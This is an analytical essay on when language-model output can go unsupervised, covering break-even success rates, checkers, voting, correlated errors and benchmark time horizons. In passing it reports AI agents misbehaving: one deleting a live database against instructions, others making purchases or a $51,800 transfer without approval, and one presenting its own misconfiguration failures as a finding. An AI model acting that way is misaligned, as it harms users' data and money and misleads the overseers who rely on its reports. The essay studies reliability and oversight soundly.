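An LLM tutor's mistakes aren't always harmful. The study of statistics feedback suggests that students who are sure they have found an error may learn more from the extra work, though it didn't test this. Teachers and textbooks also make mistakes, but a misprint in a textbook is the same for everyone, so a teacher can correct it once for the whole class. When 30 students each have their own conversation with an LLM, nobody else may ever see a mistake in one of them.

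Verified solutions reduce this problem because a teacher can check each solution once for use in every conversation, but they don't guarantee correct feedback. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Homework Assessment in Circuit Analysis*, gave GPT-4o the official solution with each of 283 pieces of real student homework and instructed it not to treat equivalent decimals and fractions as errors. Even so, the model marked one student's −16/6 as wrong, giving −8/3 as the correct answer, and corrected another's 26.4 cents to $0.264.

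Some of the same researchers later found ways to prevent most of these mistakes. In *Enhancing Large Language Models for Automated Homework Assessment in Undergraduate Circuit Analysis* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o judged one aspect of the homework at a time, using a written description of the circuit and hints about errors it had made before. On introductory topics, the share of correct assessments rose from 75% to 98%.

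## At what success rate is unsupervised use ruled out?

Liu and colleagues judged that Llama, the model they ran 500 times on each beam problem, lacked the reliability that practical engineering requires. Few engineers would disagree, but a success rate can't settle such a question alone. A model that is right 70% of the time is useless for sizing a beam and perfectly adequate for suggesting a title for the report. The argument against unsupervised use has four premises:

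1. A run gives a wrong answer with probability 1 − p.
2. Wrong answers look like right ones.
3. Nobody catches them before they take effect.
4. On average, the wrong answers cost more than the right ones are worth.

If all four hold, the user would do better without the model. The first is true by definition, as long as p is specific to the task at hand and isn't an average over easier and harder tasks.

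Failures are often easy to notice. Most of the SAP2000 scripts that GPT-5.4 wrote for building frames would not load, which an engineer would see immediately. Other failures are much harder to see. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which reports on models attempting the work of staff at the research group Epoch AI, describes one of each kind. Claude Fable 5.1 designed a chart so crowded that a designer would reject it on sight. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with the token budget set too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reader would have had to check the settings to discover the mistake.

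The third premise is what "unsupervised" means at the moment of use. Someone may still notice an error after the office has ordered the steel, for example a fabricator who wonders why one beam is so much lighter than its neighbours, but the office can't count on that.

The fourth premise is about money, time and harm, and it needs some arithmetic.

### The break-even success rate

Let B be the benefit of a right answer and L the loss from a wrong one that nobody detects, both compared with not using the model at all. On average, a run is worth

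pB − (1 − p)L,

which is positive only if

p > L/(B + L).

| Loss from an undetected error | Success probability needed |
|---|---|
| Equal to the benefit of a right answer | 50% |
| 10 times the benefit | 90.9% |
| 100 times the benefit | 99.0% |
| 1,000 times the benefit | 99.9% |

With a success rate of p = 0.7, unchecked use is worthwhile only if an error does less than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as much harm as a right answer does good. An undersized beam does far more harm than that, since a right answer from the chatbot saves only a few minutes.

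Doing better than no use isn't enough, because the user can also check the answer. Suppose a check costs c and detects a wrong answer with probability d. It prevents an average loss of (1 − p)dL, so it pays when

c < (1 − p)dL.

If an undetected error costs 1,000 and a check that catches 80% of errors costs 20, the check prevents an average loss of 800 × (1 − p) per run, where p is the success rate. This is more than the check costs when p is below 97.5%. The next table adds a benefit of 100 for each right answer and shows the average value of a run.

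| p | Without a check | With a check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −230 | −10 |
| 0.80 | −120 | 20 |
| 0.90 | −10 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 45 | 65 |
| 0.975 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| 0.99 | 89 | 77 |

For this user, the best option is not to use the model when its success rate p is below 73.3%, and to use it and check every answer when p is between 73.3% and 97.5%. Unchecked use is better than no use once p exceeds 90.9%, but it is worth less than checked use until p reaches 97.5%. In general, unsupervised use is the best of the three options only when p is above both L/(B + L) and 1 − c/(dL).

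The benefit of a right answer determines which of the two limits matters. If a right answer is worth 20, the same as a check costs, checked use never makes a profit, and the model is worth using only when p exceeds 98.0%.

The rule assumes that a caught error costs nothing further and that the checker never rejects a right answer. It also treats L as a single number, although the cost of an error can vary widely. If 99 errors out of 100 cost 10 each and the other costs 100,000, the average is about 1,010, close to the L in the example. A user could work with such a model for months, see only the small losses and conclude that L is 10. Rabanser and colleagues define risk similarly, as the probability of a violation times its expected severity. But they keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time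 and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

B and L may also fall on different people. An engineering office keeps the time it saves, while the people under the floor bear most of the risk. An office that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too low.

The user also has to estimate p. Showing with 95% confidence that p is above 97.5% takes 119 runs without a failure. After 50, the lower bound is 94.2%, and at that success rate checking is still worthwhile. A user who goes by the best estimate would stop checking sooner, because with the uniform prior, 50 successes already put the chance that the next run fails at 1.9%. Strictly speaking, this user is following the expected-value rule, but the rule depends on a sensible prior, and someone who stops checking also stops collecting evidence about p.

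### Errors that cost little

A low success rate can be good enough when errors do little harm. Suppose a programmer asks for a short command that would take five minutes to look up. If the command fails, the programmer sees an error message and has wasted one minute. The break-even success rate is 1/(5 + 1), or 17%.

The break-even success rate is lower when users can spot some of the errors, even if the errors they miss cause large losses. In the example with B = 100 and L = 1,000, suppose the user immediately recognises nine out of ten wrong answers and discards them without loss. The average loss from a wrong answer drops from 1,000 to 100, and the break-even rate drops from 90.9% to 50%.

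Hong and colleagues report that Epoch now partly automates one task of this kind, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable one on the first try most of the time. That success rate would be alarming for a structural beam, but it's fine for a chart because anyone who looks at a bad one can ask for another.

Agents' errors are less often minor because agents take actions as well as answer questions. Rabanser and colleagues list an assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The same agent can be safe to leave unsupervised with a copy of the database but not with the original, even if p is identical, because L is small for the copy.

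### Ten calculations instead of one

Llama's average success rate for a single point load on a simply supported beam is 87.1%. At that rate, the chance that ten independent calculations are all correct is 0.871¹⁰, or 25%. At a success rate of 99%, the chance is 90%.

These figures don't always justify a higher threshold. If the ten beams are in ten different buildings, ten calculations bring ten times the expected loss and ten times the expected benefit, so the break-even p for each calculation stays the same.

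The threshold for each step is higher when a single error spoils the whole job. Structural engineers, for example, use the load on a floor to calculate the load on the beams, then the columns and finally the foundations, so an error in the floor load makes every later figure wrong. For a ten-step job to succeed 97.5% of the time, each step must succeed 99.75% of the time. For a 100-step job, each step must succeed 99.975% of the time.

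Multiplying the success rates of the steps is valid only if the steps are independent, and they often aren't. A model that misreads the span on a drawing will also get wrong every later calculation that uses it. Agents can also notice and repair their own mistakes. The table shows how much these two effects matter for ten steps with an error rate of 12.9% each.

| How errors arise | Chance that all ten are right at the end |
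|---|---|
| Independently at each step | 25% |
| Independently, but the agent later repairs four out of five | 77% |
| From one misreading that spoils all ten steps or none | 87% |

The last case is less reassuring than it looks, because the expected number of wrong calculations is still 1.29, the same as with independent errors and no repairs. The errors also all occur together, which is probably worse than having them spread out, as with ten undersized beams in one building rather than one in each of ten buildings.

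One error can also make later errors more likely, for instance when an agent adjusts the rest of its work to fit a false assumption. The exact chance that a whole job succeeds is the product of each step's chance of success given that all the earlier steps succeeded. Those conditional probabilities are rarely available, so for long jobs it is better to measure the success rate of the whole job directly.

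### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, does this for software work. It pays skilled people to complete a large set of tasks and records how long they take. Agents then attempt each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts success from the human completion time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and defines the 80% horizon in the same way. Both horizons measure human working time, and the model itself usually needs much less.

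Moving from 50% to 80% shortens the horizon drastically. These estimates date from February to May 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 h 42 min | 54 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min |

METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new measurements from an updated set, which includes tasks that take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The week-long figure is probably the 50%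 horizon, METR's usual headline figure. A model that fails half the time on week-long jobs is impressive, but hardly anyone could leave it to do them unsupervised.

A 99% horizon would be more useful for deciding when to stop checking, but METR doesn't publish one. Estimating one would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Fitting METR's type of curve to each model's two published points doesn't give a reliable estimate. It puts the 99% horizon at about 20 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6 and about four minutes for Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though Claude's 50% horizon is twice Gemini's.

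The horizons can also be used to test whether success rates multiply as tasks get longer. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent might run a constant risk of failing for each minute a task would take a human, and never recover from a failure. If so, its 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon, but in the table it is between 10% and 26%. Success therefore falls more gradually with length than a constant risk predicts, partly because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty, so models fail some short tasks and solve some long ones.

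The gap between the two horizons may be somewhat exaggerated, because METR (2026) expects uncertainty in the human completion times to lower the 80% horizons and raise the best models' 50% horizons. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR is very unsure of that figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the trend is more certain than any one model's horizon.

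A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans doesn't always make it harder for models by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for models than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

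A horizon also doesn't give p for a particular task. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which was around its horizon at the time. It never succeeded on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company that could recognise the first third in advance might leave those tasks to the model, even though its average across all three groups is near 50%. But if "always" means six successes in six runs, the 95% lower bound on p for any one of those tasks is only 61%.

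### Models doing real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have clear success criteria that software can check, whereas everyday work is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on the company's own use of agents. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), these agents complete 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed on 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. All of these success rates are far below the 97.5% in the worked example. Researchers still spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, which makes sense if a competent person reviews the results and a failed attempt wastes little more than computing time.

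*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that horizons based on METR's data badly overstate what agents can do in real work. Naam compares an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September with data from inside OpenAI and Google. That estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the company figures are about 12 and 9 minutes.

The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from a general capability index. The longest 80% horizon in the table above is about 3 hours, or 15 times OpenAI's figure. Real assignments can also be unclear or impossible, an objection Naam discusses, and one impossible assignment in five would keep even a perfect agent from exceeding 80%. Even so, a factor of 15 is a good reason not to let an agent work unsupervised based on a benchmark horizon.

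Epoch's tests of models on its own staff's work are stricter still. In the October round, the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. An employee's work has to meet all the criteria, so this is not a success probability of 0.65. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer versions of both leaders. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are about equal on Epoch's benchmark index. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

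Epoch's standard is demanding, since people's first drafts often need revision too. The tasks also come from one small organisation, and Epoch removed the basic chart task once a model could do it, which lowers the scores. Still, these are the best models available, and a manager who relied on benchmark scores would have expected them to do much better.

Models seem to be weakest on tasks where supervision is hardest to replace. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Training by trial and error works well in mathematics and coding because software can check the answers. On open-ended work, models are harder to train and their mistakes are harder to catch, so p and d are both likely to be low.

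### Safety targets and the engineer's signature

Where failures can kill people, engineers work to targets that make 97.5% look reckless.

| Source of the target | What it limits | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Eurocode EN 1990, ordinary buildings | Structural failure in 50 years | about 7 in 100,000 |
| IEC 61508, strictest level (SIL 4) | Failure of a safety system when something calls on it | below 1 in 10,000 |
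| US aviation authority (FAA) | Catastrophic failure | one in a billion flight hours |

(Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 limit as 1 in 100,000. In the standard, that is the lower end of the SIL 4 band for systems that act only on demand.)

These numbers don't apply directly to a model's calculations. They concern whole structures and systems, and cover causes such as an exceptionally heavy load or unusually weak steel. The Eurocode figure comes from a target reliability index, β, of 3.8, which is the number of standard deviations between expected behaviour and failure on a bell curve. It leaves out human error, and the code warns that the actual frequency of failure depends significantly on it. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* illustrates the difference between a model's accuracy and a structure's reliability. Its small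 fine-tuned model picked the right category of method 65% of the time, while validated solvers calculated the structure's β and failure probability.

As a rough calculation, suppose a model gets 1% of beams wrong and a checker misses 20% of these errors. Then 0.2% of the beams in the finished design are wrong, which is 28 times the Eurocode target. To meet that target, safety margins and later reviews would have to prevent at least 27 out of 28 of these errors from causing a collapse. Many would not cause one anyway, because some errors make a beam stronger than necessary and codes include a safety margin. The beam from the first section, with two-thirds of the strength it needs, might stand for years if the overall margin is about 1.5, but it would have almost no spare strength for an unusual load.

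Testing can't show that a system meets the aviation target, because by the earlier rule of thumb that would take about three billion flight hours without a failure. Aircraft makers therefore also rely on redundant parts, analysis of how each part can fail, and strict control of software development. Anyone who wanted to claim that an unsupervised language model meets that target would need comparable evidence about the system around it.

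Professional rules also limit unsupervised use, whatever the value of p. In the United States, the code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbids engineers to sign plans that weren't prepared under their direction and control. An engineer who seals a chatbot's calculation without reviewing it breaks that rule even if the answer is right. Engineers have trusted software for decades without redoing its arithmetic, but an established structural program gives the same result for the same input, many users have tested it, and the engineer still checks the input and whether the result is plausible. With a chatbot, much of what needs checking is its interpretation of the problem.

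### Human errors and human checkers

The alternative to a model is usually a person, who also makes mistakes. Suppose the person errs with probability e, and using the model instead saves work worth w, whether or not the answer is right. The model's additional errors cost (1 − p − e)L on average, so replacing the person pays if

p > 1 − e − w/L.

With L = 1,000 and w = 20, the model needs p above 98% to replace a person who never makes mistakes, but only above 96% to replace someone who makes mistakes 2% of the time. If the model makes no more errors than the person, and its errors are no more harmful and no harder to catch, the size of L does not matter.

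People make errors too. *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors*, Raymond Panko's review of experiments and audits, found mistakes in a few percent of formulas. At 3% per formula, a spreadsheet with 50 independent formulas has only a 22% chance of being free of errors. Comparing the error rate per formula with a model's success rate on a whole program would be unfair, because the program may contain hundreds of such steps. A fair comparison would give engineers and models the same problems and tools, and include the checks that each would normally get.

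Those checks are the main reason that human error rates are tolerable. Engineering offices have someone else look over the work because people make mistakes. In one of Panko's experiments, people who inspected a spreadsheet alone found 63% of the errors, and groups of three found 83%. A handbook for nuclear power plants by Swain and Guttmann (1983) estimates that a checker doing routine work has a 10% chance of missing an error with written instructions and a 20% chance without. These estimates are partly expert judgments, but they suggest that d = 0.8 in the worked example is realistic for a well-organised check and optimistic for a check by a tired colleague. If an office drops the check when it brings in a model, the model's unchecked work has to be far better than people's unchecked work to match what people achieve with checking.

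Even if the check stays in place, d may fall because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without enough scrutiny. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast X-rays with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group chose the correct category for 82% of the images when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group's rate fell from 80% to 20%.

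These rates are a useful guide to how far d could fall, although reading an X-ray is different from checking a beam, and some of the images may have been hard to classify even without a suggestion. The table uses the values from the earlier example, B = 100, L = 1,000 and c = 20.

| Detection rate d | Checked use is the best option when p is |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 73.3% to 97.5% |
| 0.63 (one person inspecting a spreadsheet) | 83.0% to 96.8% |
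| 0.46 (most experienced radiologists) | 87.5% to 95.7% |
| 0.20 (least experienced radiologists) | never |

A worse checker lowers the p at which it becomes rational to stop checking, because each check achieves less. Unchecked use is no safer as a result, and it is still worthwhile only when p is above 90.9%. A worse checker also considerably raises the p needed for checked use to be worthwhile. With d = 0.2, checking costs more than it saves at every p at which the model is worth using.

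People who check answers catch more errors when they expect them. The engineering students who caught about 92% of GPT-5.1's wrong solutions were looking for mistakes, and half of the solutions they saw were wrong. An engineer who reviews a model with p = 0.99 will see on average 99 correct answers for every wrong one, which makes it hard to stay alert.

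## Can retries, voting or checking make up for an unreliable run?

Model runs usually cost far less than an engineer's time, so an office that can't trust one run might ask for several. The gain depends mostly on how the office turns those answers into one decision.

### Retries with a checker

At p = 0.7, at least one of three runs succeeds 97.3% of the time. A user with a perfect checker can reach that rate with an average of only 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 = 1.39 runs, because they stop at the first success. Substituting the calculated support forces of a beam into the equilibrium equations is close to a perfect check, as long as the equations describe the right beam. Most checkers let some wrong answers through.

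Let f be the probability that the checker accepts a wrong answer, and suppose it always accepts right ones. A run then produces an accepted right answer with probability p and an accepted wrong one with probability (1 − p)f. If the user keeps trying until something passes, the final answer is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a single run is correct with probability p = 0.7, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts a fraction f = 0.2 of wrong ones. If the model retries until the checker accepts an answer, that answer has a 92% chance of being correct, and allowing more retries cannot raise this figure. With p = 0.1 and the same checker, the chance is only 36%.

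On a single task, the expected share of errors among accepted answers stays the same however many tries the user allows. Across a mix of easy and hard tasks, the share rises with the number of tries allowed, because easy tasks pass early and later tries go mostly to hard ones. In the next table, half the tasks have p = 0.9, half have p = 0.1, and f is 0.2.

| Tries allowed | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted | Errors among accepted answers |
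|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% | 17% |
| 2 | 57.2% | 16.6% | 26.2% | 22% |
| 5 | 63.3% | 27.0% | 9.7% | 30% |
| 10 | 66.1% | 32.0% | 1.9% | 33% |

For every 100 tasks, the second try adds about seven right answers and nearly seven wrong ones. It is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 1.1 times the benefit of a right one. When errors do a lot of harm, it is better to hand the task to a person after the first answer is rejected than to try again.

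Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern on two sets of short programming problems with incomplete tests. Once they counted the harm from wrong programs that passed, the best number of tries was often below ten. Lower success on one try was strongly correlated with a higher rate of false passes, so they concluded that no amount of retrying would let a weak model match a sufficiently strong one. The models they tested are now obsolete, but tests still let flawed programs pass. In the SWE-PROOF study, about a quarter of the Claude Opus 4.8 solutions that passed every hidden test were flawed.

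A check is also weak if it relies on the same misunderstanding as the answer. For example, the circuit-solving system's simulator checked an answer using the same misread diagram behind that answer.

### Majority voting

Many tasks have no checker, and a common substitute is to run the model several times and take the most common answer. Researchers call this self-consistency. If there is only one possible wrong answer, a vote of five is right when at least three runs are, which has probability

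10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

| One run (p) | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

Voting makes the most common answer even more likely to be returned. If a single run is correct with probability p = 0.7, voting removes many of the random slips. At p = 0.4 it makes the error more frequent, and the error appears to have the support of several runs. Voting also needs runs that vary, so it doesn't help on a deterministic server, which returns the same output each time.

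Voting also works better when the wrong answers differ from each other. If the model is right in 40% of runs and its wrong answers are all different, the right answer needs only two of five votes to win, and it wins at least 66% of the time. Voting helps less with the floor beam, because the typical mistake there, using the formula for clamped ends, always gives 30.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. The study tested two Qwen3 models, each with and without its reasoning phase. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, reasoning raised the rate from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger. The rate rose in all ten comparisons across five tests.

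Reasoning therefore makes errors harder to correct by voting, but it also makes them less common. With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half the runs were right fell by a factor of 2.7. Across eight models on MATH-500, voting over eight runs closed about a quarter of the gap between a single run's score and a perfect score, with or without reasoning.

Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering it on individual tasks. If half the tasks have p = 0.7 and half have p = 0.4, a vote of five raises the average from 55% to 58%, but accuracy rises only on the first half and falls on the second. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the GPQA Diamond science questions for one small model and on 65.7% for another. Taking fewer votes doesn't solve this because, as *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) explains, it changes how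 noisy the vote is but not which answer the model gives most often.

In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) counted the gains and losses from overriding the vote separately. They tested three open-weight reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics problems, taking a majority vote over 16 runs. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the right answer was among the 16 in 87.7%. So even a perfect judge choosing among those answers could have corrected only 43% of the wrong votes.

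They then overrode the vote whenever at least five of eight additional attempts agreed on a different answer. More reasoning by the same model rarely changed anything. Having the model write programs and then running them corrected 2.8 errors per 100 cases and introduced 0.7. Raising the threshold to six of eight meant that programs corrected 2.6 and introduced none. Running code also helped in the beam study, although a program that describes the wrong beam still gives the wrong answer. Asking a stronger model corrected up to nine errors per 100 cases, but combining the two models never clearly beat a vote by the stronger model alone.

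### Errors that models share

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes, which makes a vote between them less useful. If 15 models erred independently and each was right 80% of the time, their majority would be right 99.6% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a vote of 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The vote scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

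*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, more accurate models are more likely to give the same wrong answer than less accurate ones.

A system that only selects among its models' answers must fail whenever they are all wrong (Chen, 2026, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*). All 67 models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, which caps the accuracy of any vote among them at 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%, so a perfect selector could gain 11 points. But in a separate test with 15 models, four methods for choosing the best model for each question captured almost none of the possible gain.

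Votes among three models from that group of 15 scored lower on average than the best of the three alone, by 2 points on an easier set of questions and 10 on a harder one, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one. When Chen matched the models for accuracy, votes among three different models scored an average of 2.7 points higher than votes among three runs of the best one. Mixing models can therefore help modestly, but the office has to know that they are about equally accurate.

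The format of a test can also hide shared errors. Chen posed 79 of the GPQA questions with and without answer options. There were ten questions that every model got wrong without the options, and practically none with them. Engineering calculations rarely come with answer options, so multiple-choice results probably make voting look safer than it would be in an engineering office.

Shared errors also weaken a model that checks another model's work. Suppose two models wrongly accept false claims with probabilities e₁ and e₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The probability that both accept a false claim is

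e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

With error rates of 10% and 5%, the chance that both err is 0.5% if the errors are independent and 2.5% if their correlation (ρ) is 0.3. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on fixed true and false claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

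Choosing a checker from a different model family barely helped, and the checker's accuracy mattered more. When the researchers read the models' judgments from their internal activity, errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the activity, and rose slightly with another.

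Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must have made a shared mistake. The test misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so models can pass it and still be wrong.

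### Voting at every step

Voting has worked best on a long task that people had already divided into tiny steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) present a system called MAKER and test it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets each move right with probability 0.999 has practically no chance of finishing without an error.

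In MAKER, each call to the model covers one move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The system keeps calling the model until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If only one wrong answer competes, the right one wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote on one move fails about once in a billion times, and the chance of completing all the moves is 99.9%. With p = 0.99, the chance of completing them all is 34% for k = 3 and 99% for k = 4. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long tasks need few extra votes per step. MAKER got every move right with k = 3 and GPT-4.1 mini, a model that is now obsolete.

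These calculations assume that errors are independent, but the errors weren't entirely independent. One move took 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. MAKER therefore discarded any response that was over 750 tokens or in the wrong format, which reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

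The puzzle also suits this method unusually well. A short program can solve it, the prompt supplied the strategy, and every step had one correct answer that the model nearly always found. Meyerson and colleagues say it is not yet clear which real problems people can break down this way. In the structural engineering tests, most failures came from describing the structure incorrectly. If a model misreads a beam's supports in 60% of runs, waiting until one answer leads by three votes lowers the chance of a correct reading from 40% to 23%.

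### Disagreement as a warning

The office can pass disagreements to a person instead of settling them by vote. Suppose it runs each beam twice and p = 0.9, again with one competing wrong answer. The runs agree on the right answer 81% of the time, agree on the wrong one 1% of the time and disagree the other 18%. If an engineer handles the cases where the runs disagree, only 1.2% of the answers that go through unchecked are wrong.

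This result does not hold when the model makes systematic errors. Suppose p = 0.9 for 95 of 100 beams, and the model gives the same wrong answer every time on the other five.

| Runs that must all agree | Beams passed to an engineer | Errors among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no comparison) | 0% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 17% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 26% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 62% | 13.1% |

Requiring more agreement eventually makes the accepted answers worse, because it rejects good beams while the five systematic errors always pass. Ma and Zhang saw something similar when a stronger model overrode a weaker one's vote. When at least seven of eight runs agreed, 84% of the overrides corrected an error, but when all eight agreed, only 54% did. The unanimous cases came from only five questions, so the difference may be due to chance.

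In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested whether low agreement between runs warns of a wrong answer, using 265,000 answers, mostly from a course in which students ran GPT-4.1 models 50 times per question. Accuracy rose with agreement in all twelve comparisons, but the correlation was weak to moderate (0.20 to 0.59). The table shows how often the most common answer to a GPQA question was wrong, both overall and when at least 80% of runs agreed on it. The overall error rates are calculated from the published accuracies.

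| Model | Wrong overall | Wrong with at least 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 20% |

For GPT-4.1, agreement was almost useless as a filter. It was much more informative for Sonnet, but one in five accepted answers was still wrong. The Claude figures come from a small extra test of 48 questions with ten runs each, and some of the official answers may be wrong.

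A model's stated confidence is no clear improvement on agreement between runs as a sign that an answer is correct. Ding asked GPT-4.1 mini to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 on 50 GPQA questions. The ratings had a correlation of 0.21 with correctness, compared with 0.31 for agreement between runs, but the sample was too small to tell which is better. Eleven questions had no usable rating.

Althoubi tried 280 combinations of method, model and test, and weighting votes by confidence did not reliably beat a plain majority in any of them. For one model, a higher probability on the answer's tokens predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on. An office using such a signal would have to retest it after any change to the model or its settings.

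An agent's actions offer another warning sign. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The models were fairly consistent in which tools they used and in what order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The details they gave the tools, such as search terms, varied more, with an average similarity of 0.69.

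When the sequence of tools was stable, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it varied more. Variation in the details was not significantly related to correctness. Yagubyan concludes that the tool sequence can indicate reliability when no answer key is available, and notes that 60% of differences between runs began in the first two steps.

The link between tool sequence and correctness comes partly from the study's scoring, because a run that skipped a required tool automatically counted as wrong. Vague requests may also have made agents both less consistent and less successful. Some differences in detail matter little, such as whether an agent searches for "Alice" or "alice", but others can be serious. The Gemini run in the banking study that transferred $51,800 without approval used the same kind of action as a correct transfer, so a monitor that checked only the tool sequence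 might miss an error in the amount.

### Attempts that share records

Independent runs have no record of earlier attempts, so a later run can repeat an earlier one's mistake. In *Can It Actually Work?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when later attempts can use the records of earlier ones. Their agents designed 46 kinds of mechanism, from clamps to alarm clocks. A physical simulation tested whether each design performed all its required functions, so the researchers could tell which attempts had succeeded.

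| Grok 4.6 | Mechanisms solved, out of 46 |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 19 |
| Any of eight independent attempts | 24 |
| Up to eight attempts with shared records | 36 |

Independent attempts added five solved mechanisms, while attempts with shared records added 17. Independent attempts helped so little because success was concentrated on certain mechanisms. Seven were solved in all eight attempts and 22 in none. The 22 included a utility knife and a gravity timer that Grok had solved in its original single attempt. On average, 35% of the independent attempts succeeded. If every mechanism had had that same chance of success, eight attempts would have solved about 97% of them.

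The records contain earlier designs, tests and feedback, so a later attempt can repair a design instead of starting again. Another experiment in the study supports this explanation. When the simulation returned only "pass" or "fail" during a single attempt, with no details of what had gone wrong, Grok's successes fell from 19 to eight and GPT-6 Astra's from 22 to zero. Astra's drop was partly due to stopping early, as it delivered unfinished work on 43 of the 46 tasks.

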